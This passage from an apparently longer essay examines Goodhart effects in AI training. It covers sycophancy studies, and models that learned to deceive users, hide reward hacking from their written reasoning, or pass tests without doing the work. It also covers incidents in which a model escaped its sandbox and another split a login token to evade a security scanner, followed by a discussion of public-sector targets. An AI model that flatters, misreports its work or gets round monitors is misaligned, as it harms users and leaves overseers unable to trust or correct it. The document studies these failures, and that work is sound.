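Wen's graders were looking for the right answer, but people who ask for personal advice may also want to hear that they did nothing wrong. **Sycophancy** means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is accurate or good for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how common sycophancy is and whether people mind it.

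Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every post. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In the final version of the paper, published in *Science* in 2026, they report that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

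In the first of two experiments in the 2025 version, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of one of four such posts. Half read a reply that took their side, based on what GPT-4o had written. The others read a reply in the same style that agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

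The table shows how average ratings from people who got the agreeable AI compared with those from people who got the critical one.

| What participants rated | Imagined disputes | Their own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
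| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People described the agreeable AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. They would presumably have used such words less if they had noticed the AI flattering them. None of the personal traits that Cheng and colleagues measured, including personality and attitudes to AI, significantly changed the effect. The *Science* version reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the effect persisted when the AI used a neutral tone and when researchers told people the response came from an AI.

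The experiment with real conflicts has an important weakness, because it compares an AI that always supports the user with one that always criticises. It doesn't show how people would rate balanced advice, or how much of the difference came from the criticism. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants who felt more in the right may well have been right. The imagined disputes have a clearer standard for who was right, but only if the forum judged them correctly. Both experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, which may differ from what they would have done.

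Even so, the quality ratings are a problem for developers, because training on them would have rewarded the AI that left people less willing to make amends. The 9% difference is modest, and a developer reading individual ratings might not notice it, but RLHF can exploit any consistent difference.

### Harm to a small share of users

Training on users' ratings also creates a danger that mostly doesn't arise with paid raters, because a model may know something about the user who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, since experimenting on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

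At first, the model could get every simulated user to reward bad behaviour. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, despite the model's earlier safety training. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In another setting, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

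The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Each user had a short description, and the descriptions of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the others appropriate advice. In one demonstration, it gave opposite advice to two users with the same problem because their descriptions differed. The effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

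This kind of harm barely shows up in averages. If every conversation with the susceptible users goes badly and every other conversation goes well, the overall rate of harmful answers is only 2%. Average satisfaction will be high, because the users who get harmful advice like it too.

Standard safety tests were even worse at detecting the harmful behaviour than an average over users would have been, because their questions lacked the cues that triggered it. On tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total in some runs. This improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, so someone relying on the scores would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

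Reading real conversations would be a better check. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one. Any careful reader should recognise encouragement to take drugs, so this failure stays hidden only if nobody reads the conversations where it happens. But the developer usually has access to these conversations and outside testers don't. Detecting a rarer harm would require a larger sample, and detecting a subtler one would require a more expert reader.

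The simulated users are the main limitation. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure as a setting, so it isn't an estimate of how many real people are susceptible. They also acknowledge that one of their other settings was unrealistic, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same general pattern, though, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

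Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. This matters because developers increasingly read this reasoning to find out what their models are doing.

### A penalty on written reasoning

METR concluded from models' written reasoning that some models knew users wouldn't want them to cheat, and cheated anyway. Training can make this evidence less reliable, as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) explains. Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning.

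Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

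Suppose the model made 100 hacks in some period at the start, mentioning 89 and leaving out 11. If the 26% increase applies to the hacks themselves, it made 126 in a similar period at the end, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. Unmentioned hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The model's use of hacking vocabulary fell much further than that, so it probably also said less about the hacks it still mentioned.

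This is a Goodhart effect on a measure of honesty. The true goal is reasoning that reports what the model did, and the proxy is reasoning that admits to no shortcuts. Before the penalty, the reasoning gave away nearly nine hacks in ten. The penalty then acted on the admission:

shortcut → mention in the reasoning → penalty

A model can reduce this penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. If two models take the same shortcut, only the one that mentions it loses reward. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, as with the police force that lowers its crime figure by making its report forms longer.

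An overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model was hacking more. Google could see the problem because it also measured hacking in the solutions. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

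This was one small run with one comparison. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so reading its reasoning would have caught most of them. But the trend was in the wrong direction, and Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A KL penalty, though it has a different purpose, can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* uses openly available models to reproduce Anthropic's experiment on cheating that spreads to other behaviour. Models trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack, but their reasoning described genuinely solving the problem. This is probably because the penalty discourages unusual text, and a model that has never hacked would normally write about solving the problem. Models trained without the penalty showed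 more misbehaviour of other kinds, so removing it has a drawback.

How far developers can trust a model's written reasoning also depends on how well the model can control it. Vincent Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026, but that the test didn't exist when Google released the model. So nobody could have used the score at release to decide how much to rely on the model's reasoning.

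### Whether AI can help the graders

The main counterargument is that grading can improve along with the models. A more capable AI can also be a more capable critic. It might list the flaws in an answer for a person to check, write tests for a program, or break a long task into parts that people can judge. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. These methods rely on objections often being easier to check than to think of. For example, a reader who can't check a whole passage in three minutes can still check whether a particular quotation appears in it.

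The results from Wen and colleagues give some idea of how good a critic would have to be. With the first reward model on the reading task, graders accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. To bring the second figure back down to the first, a critic would have to expose 37% of the wrong answers that graders now accept, since

1 − 41.0/65.1 ≈ 0.37

The corresponding figures are 33% for the other reward model and 38% for programming. These seem achievable, but reaching them would only return graders to their earlier, already poor performance. The calculation also assumes that graders believe the critic when it is right and that it doesn't persuade them to reject good answers.

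Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance hadn't tested it on subtle errors that mislead people. Errors planted by researchers may be a poor substitute. An earlier study used a model's internal activity to detect faults planted in programs, with a score of 99.3%. This score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector, with several improvements, on their own RLHF-trained programming model, and it did little better than guessing. A critic that is very good at finding planted errors could also do much worse on errors that weren't planted.

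Williams and colleagues tested AI judges on faults that training had produced. They used GPT-4o-mini, which was more capable than the model they were training, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a simple instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale, and training the model against the rejected conversations. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was best in every setting, and their benefits didn't reliably add up when combined.

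In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, a fault that is harder to recognise and so more likely to persist. A user with a nonexistent booking will find out by the time they reach the airport, but one who decides not to travel may never learn that the tool failed.

The judge did better in the therapy and political settings, where it recognised much of the harmful behaviour. The model still learned harmful behaviour in those settings from borderline conversations the judge had let through. An AI judge can thus be good at spotting obvious harm after training but a weak safeguard during it, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge accepts.

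The 2026 experiments also show that automated grading helps only partly. Audits by stronger reward models modestly improved the rent-seeking models, but the open reward models in the *HARVE* tests still missed many exploits.

Adding more AI judges helps most if they make different mistakes. If each of two judges misses 20% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of bad answers will get past both. If they have the same blind spots, 20% still will. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that AI judges pass their blind spots on to the models they train, and that repeatedly training a model and its judge together can stabilise those blind spots instead of removing them. Judges from different developers might be more independent, but they may have learned from much of the same text.

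Even a perfect critic of the text would miss some failures. For example, only a log of the model's actions could reveal the broken promises in *The Compliance Gap*. When the reasoning became less candid, Google's analysis of the solutions likewise provided evidence from outside it.

Developers can make such evidence more reliable by keeping it out of the reward, so that training doesn't directly push the model towards satisfying it. But if a company tests ten versions of a model with a separate grader and releases the one that scores best, it is still selecting for that grader's mistakes, though far less intensively than training would. Eventually the company may need another grader to check that one.

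## What has been observed in deployed AI systems

In April 2025, three of the four kinds of check that OpenAI used on new versions of ChatGPT favoured an update to GPT-4o, the default model. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained the failure in a short apology, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Later that year the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about this and related problems, so outsiders know more about this failure than about most.

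### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. Some measure whether answers are correct, safe or helpful, and others measure whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. This closely resembles Manheim's accidental steering, except that a single company made all the changes.

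The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's fixed test sets covered mathematics, coding and general chat, and its safety tests dealt mostly with users who want to do harm. No test required for launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release, in what the company calls "vibe checks", said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI released it on the strength of the test results despite these doubts.

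The warning sounds much less vague in the Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It reports that engineers had built many candidate versions, and that users preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and set up an internal channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both of them OpenAI followed the metrics.

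The A/B test was unlikely to catch the model's flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then chose among versions partly by users' approval, so users' weakness for flattery affected both steps. Only the testers were likely to make different mistakes, but their judgement wasn't expressed as a number.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One got it to say that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants mostly failed to notice when an AI was flattering them. ChatGPT's users probably did better because they could try absurd ideas on the model and compare its replies with those that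 others had posted.

The rollback only partly supports the view that people notice bad proxies and fix them, because the version that OpenAI restored, known as GG and dating from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back no further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. The flagrant sycophancy lasted days, but the milder form lasted months. OpenAI made the less validating GPT-5 the default in August, more than four months after GG came out.

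Signs that ChatGPT's sycophancy might be harming users were hard to interpret at first. In March, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person had. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The Times found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how much the sycophancy contributed, since some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people.

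OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. However, it kept using the same proxy. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company had found that making its product safer for vulnerable people hurt the figure it was watching, which gave it a reason to undo some of the safety changes.

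### How users rate conversations that harm them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) directly compared users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with signs of harm. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, with a tool that showed them summaries instead of private text. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In some, Claude agreed with users that relatives and intelligence services were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them when to send them.

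Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% (about 720 conversations in the sample), and signs of actions that the user's own values didn't support appeared in 0.018% (about 270). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

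The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings tended to be well below average when users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, but were above average when users had come to believe something false. The ratings therefore reflect harm mainly when the user has recognised it.

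It is unclear whether this is a Goodhart effect. The ratings are clearly a bad proxy for the user's interests in these conversations, but optimisation may not have made the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one way it might have contributed. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection hardly changed the share of disempowering answers, so on these prompts that reward model would have neither caused the problem nor fixed it.

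The trend over time is equally ambiguous. Among rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and a better model makes fewer ordinary mistakes, so 40 complaints about such mistakes disappear. The share with disempowerment potential would rise from 5% to 8.3% even if Claude treated vulnerable users exactly as before.

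The study's measurements are also proxies. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the classifying, so a blind spot in Claude could affect both the conversations and how they were classified. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low because they couldn't see what people did after closing the chat.

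### Work that looks finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. He found this problem in technical work, even though someone who asks an AI for software can at least run the result.

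In one case Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that its tasks could run concurrently and a user could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described keeping the old functions as an "additive approach" for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the rewrite, it said it hadn't.

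In a similar case, a model built a set of multi-step questions that gave away one of the intermediate answers, and showed a neat sample without mentioning this. When Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately. Another model reported that it had finished setting up some new machines, even though it had received messages that the set-up script had failed. Greenblatt saw models cheat well over half the time on certain kinds of very hard task.

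Greenblatt thinks these faults arise because developers grade hard-to-check tasks poorly during training, so models learn to do whatever makes their work look successful to the grader. If so, this is a Goodhart effect in which the goal is finished work and the proxy is the grader's impression of it. Greenblatt compares the behaviour to motivated reasoning and doesn't think the models are plotting. Most of the faults came to light as soon as someone asked the right question, which is encouraging, but a user has to suspect a problem before they know to ask. Wentworth made the same point about the fusion generator.

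Having a second AI review the work helped, but less than one might hope. Persuasive reports sometimes convinced reviewers that a model had done things it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress. Reviewers also seemed somewhat less accurate when the agents running a project had already been using reviews to steer it. In the worst-affected work, Greenblatt's combination of prompts and reviewers fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another, but a person who understood the faults had to design it.

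This evidence comes mainly from one person's experience with two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly without counts. Greenblatt acknowledges using them in unusual ways, on hard tasks and for long periods without supervision, and expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see far fewer of these problems. Some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability instead of bad incentives. For example, Opus 4.6 seemed to cheat much more than its predecessor, but Greenblatt had moved to harder tasks around its release.

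Greenblatt also gives about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, this behaviour will be much rarer or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost completely gone. These predictions concern tasks as hard for the models of 2027 as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus, so no fixed benchmark can settle them. Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist in work that is about as hard to check as to do and on which experts often disagree. Both predictions could come true in Christiano's scenario, where people repair the faults they can see.

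### What developers' own figures show

The safety reports that developers publish with their major models, called system cards, give a much more favourable picture. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model than the ones Greenblatt used, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned release so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure". *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, reports that the model failed one test of reckless actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for Opus 4.5. It also reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than one output in 10,000 and clear dishonesty in fewer than one in 500,000.

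These figures and Greenblatt's experience can both be accurate. The monitoring counted behaviour that was *clearly* dishonest. Greenblatt complains about reports that mislead by emphasis and omission, and hadn't seen Anthropic's models tell clear and deliberate lies. The rates also depend on the denominator. Suppose that a large project takes 1,000 outputs, of which only the final report is misleading, and that one output in 500 comes from such a project. Misleading reports then make up one output in 500,000, even though every large project ends with one.

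Greenblatt doubts that the improvement is as large as the card implies, partly because a fixed set of tests gets easier for each new model, as with the reward-hacking benchmarks, and partly because companies work hard to improve the measures they have. On tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, where Greenblatt assumes Anthropic was trying to improve, Mythos Preview still hacked about 20% of the time, much like earlier models. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

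### Failures inside the companies in 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes faults that the company's tests had missed in an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known open problem in geometry. When staff then began using it for other work, under monitoring, it did things that earlier models had not.

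One task was to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but under the benchmark's public instructions, entrants submit results on the website GitHub. The model followed the public instructions. It spent an hour finding a hole in its *sandbox*, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet, then published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

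In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program reassemble them while running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token.

The attempt to get the solutions is plainly reward hacking. The GitHub case is less clear, because the result was real and the model faced conflicting instructions. A Goodhart effect would explain it if training had rewarded finishing tasks and given no weight to following rules. Rule-following would then be one of the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. OpenAI hasn't said how it scored the training.

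OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of steps in a task, since the sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. When staff replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The company then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the weeks before it published the report.

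Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for its candour, but thought the monitor stops attempts to break rules without removing whatever leads the model to make them. A more capable model will find holes that nobody has thought of. He thinks trial and error can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that patching each new incident leads to a serious failure later. OpenAI's report doesn't show whether the repair fixed the underlying problem, because it doesn't include how often the model tried to break rules before and after.

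Some of Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 records. The cause looks like a mistake about where a test was running, not a faulty proxy. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's response, which included a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of other recent evaluations and found badly configured sandboxes, but no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling.

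A search for escapes could easily miss a model that filled in a form on a public website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate incident in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

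Anthropic told the police about the event on 7 October, 81 days after it happened, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Nothing in the reports suggests that the model was pursuing a score, and it did roughly what its instructions described, so this probably wasn't a Goodhart effect. The case is still informative about detection. The police site had marked the tip as spam, which spared detectives a false lead but also meant that nobody complained. The delay was this long even though the harm was small, the action was on record and the model hid nothing.

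In August, OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety concerns (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

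This is evidence against the idea that companies always follow favourable metrics, and it contrasts sharply with the decision to launch HH. The difference may be that by 2026 OpenAI had tests that gave concrete evidence of deception, whereas in 2025 the testers had only an impression. OpenAI hasn't explained what caused the deception, so it is unclear whether it was a Goodhart effect. It resembles the behaviour Greenblatt described and suggests that, five months into the predicted year, the problem was far from gone, at least at OpenAI. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

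### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

The OpenAI model that disproved a famous conjecture also failed to keep its results on Slack. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to be transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Christiano described a similar gap between tasks in the first two premises of his scenario, where it leads to a loss of control.

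There is fairly good evidence of a gap between AI systems' performance on tasks that a program can check and on tasks that it can't. Greenblatt found that models oversold their work most on tasks that a program couldn't check, and that they seemed to barely try on conceptual and written work. METR's comparison of automated tests with human review supports the same conclusion. Neither provides much evidence that the gap is growing, which would require measuring both kinds of task at two different dates.

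Such measurements are hard to get because open-ended work has no agreed score. Suppose a model's success rate on checkable tasks rises from 40% to 90% while its true success rate on open-ended tasks rises from 30% to 50%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 40, although the model has improved at both. If reviewers now mistake polish for quality and pass 80% of the open-ended work, the gap will still appear to be 10 points. So if Greenblatt is right about appearances, ordinary approval ratings will understate the gap by more each year. Reviewers could also make the opposite mistake by raising their standards as the work improves.

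Open-ended tasks can also become checkable. A mathematical argument becomes checkable once someone writes it in a language that a computer can verify, and a programming task becomes checkable once someone writes good tests for it. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make tasks checkable wherever customers complain. The tasks that remain open-ended are then increasingly difficult, so AI could seem to make no progress on "open-ended tasks" even as it masters many that used to be in that category.

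Greenblatt describes several ways companies might fix the faults that obstruct their own research. They might collect better training data for the parts of AI research that are easy to verify, or optimise a few simple metrics so well that the rest hardly matters. Neither would help safety research much, because judging the results is often the hardest part of it. Or they might find general methods for getting models to apply good habits from checkable tasks to other tasks, which would solve most of the problem as long as the models weren't scheming. All of these approaches would make AI products better at the tasks companies care about most, so strong sales would not be evidence of which one a company had chosen.

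Models also misbehave on checkable tasks. While working on a task with a well-defined score, OpenAI's model searched for other systems' solutions. A good check doesn't prevent reward hacking, but it gives people a way to discover it afterwards. The case for a gap between checkable and hard-to-check tasks is therefore strong. The gap may plausibly be widening, but the evidence for that is mostly the impressions of heavy users.

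### The episodes together, and the ones nobody has noticed

| Episode | Proxy | What revealed the problem | Time until people noticed or acted | Goodhart effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 version | Users' approval and return visits | Public complaints | Two days | Yes |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | Probably the same | Users' emails, then a pattern of crises | Over four months until a safer default | Probably |
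| Claude conversations with potential for harm | Users' ratings | A large scan of conversations | Up to a year for the trend | Faulty proxy, but no proof that optimisation caused the harm |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling work | A grader's impression | A sceptical expert user | Often only after further work | Probably |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Completing the task | Monitored internal use | Not published | Yes for the private solutions, unclear for GitHub |
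| Claude in cybersecurity tests | None evident | Not published | Not published | Probably not |
| False police tip | None evident | Notice from Anthropic | 81 days | Probably not |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not published | Internal safety tests | Before release | Unclear |

This table includes only failures that somebody noticed and made public, so it is biased toward those that are discovered quickly. Suppose half of all failures are discovered after two days and the other half after two years. A list made after one year would contain only the quick ones, and anyone who averaged the delays would conclude that failures take two days to discover. The short times in the table are good evidence that people can catch some failures quickly, but not that they catch most of them.

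The models' openness about their failures adds to the bias, because the failures that models disclose are a poor sample of what a less open model might do. OpenAI's model stated, both in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. Mowshowitz points out that models seem to escape their sandboxes mainly to finish a task and report it, and that if they also escape for other reasons, people might never hear about it. Greenblatt's models usually acknowledged their omissions when asked.

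Companies could estimate how many failures they are missing the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Two teams search the same records independently. If one team finds 50 failures and the other finds 40, with 20 in common, the second team has found 40% of the failures the first team found. If it finds the same share of all failures, there are about 100 in total, of which both teams have missed 30. But this works only if every failure is equally easy to find. If some are hard for everyone, the teams' lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low, and it will leave out any failure that neither team could recognise.

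## The record of targets in public services, schools and social media

Hospitals, schools and police forces have worked to numerical targets for decades, and investigators have since measured what some of the good-looking figures concealed. Nobody has yet had time to do this for most deployed AI.

### Hospital waiting times in England

From 2001, the government rated the NHS trusts that run England's hospitals and ambulance services from zero to three stars each year. Each rating combined about 50 measures, of which a few key targets mattered most. The government published the ratings, and managers whose trusts did badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet planning.

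Reported waiting times fell sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, although more people were using the departments. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially waited over a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients on the lists had waited that long.

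The penalties seem to have mattered more than the targets themselves. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. Once star ratings depended on the target, even the worst services reached nearly 70%.

Some of this improvement was fictitious. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and the recorded times had a suspicious spike at eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours of bringing them in. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

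According to official figures, 96% of emergency patients in 2004/05 spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported this, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but their answers suggest that the service improved, though by much less than the official figures implied.

The worst documented harm occurred at a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't count. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Follow-up care corresponds to the omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The harm was discovered because staff had filled in incident forms for individual patients.

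Misreporting was discovered slowly and haphazardly. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or more. Four of the nine had identified the problem themselves, and the other five cases emerged only after outside pressure. Spot checks at 41 trusts the following year found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Nobody audited the data systematically, even though much of it came from the trusts it was used to rate. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers had little desire for an audit because it might have cast doubt on their own success.

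### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

Pupils in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice test each May. From 1996, the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had responded by cheating. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave between 1993 and 2000.

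They combined two kinds of evidence. If a teacher fills in correct answers, the class's scores should jump one year and fall back the next, because the pupils haven't learned anything. Let g be the class's rank for improvement this year, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and h the same pupils' rank the year after. The measure was

g² + (1 − h)²

A class at the 50th percentile both times scores 0.5, while one that falls from the 95th percentile to the 5th scores about 1.8. The other evidence was patterns in the pupils' answers. A teacher in a hurry may change the answers to the same run of questions for many pupils, leaving identical blocks, or leave pupils with hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

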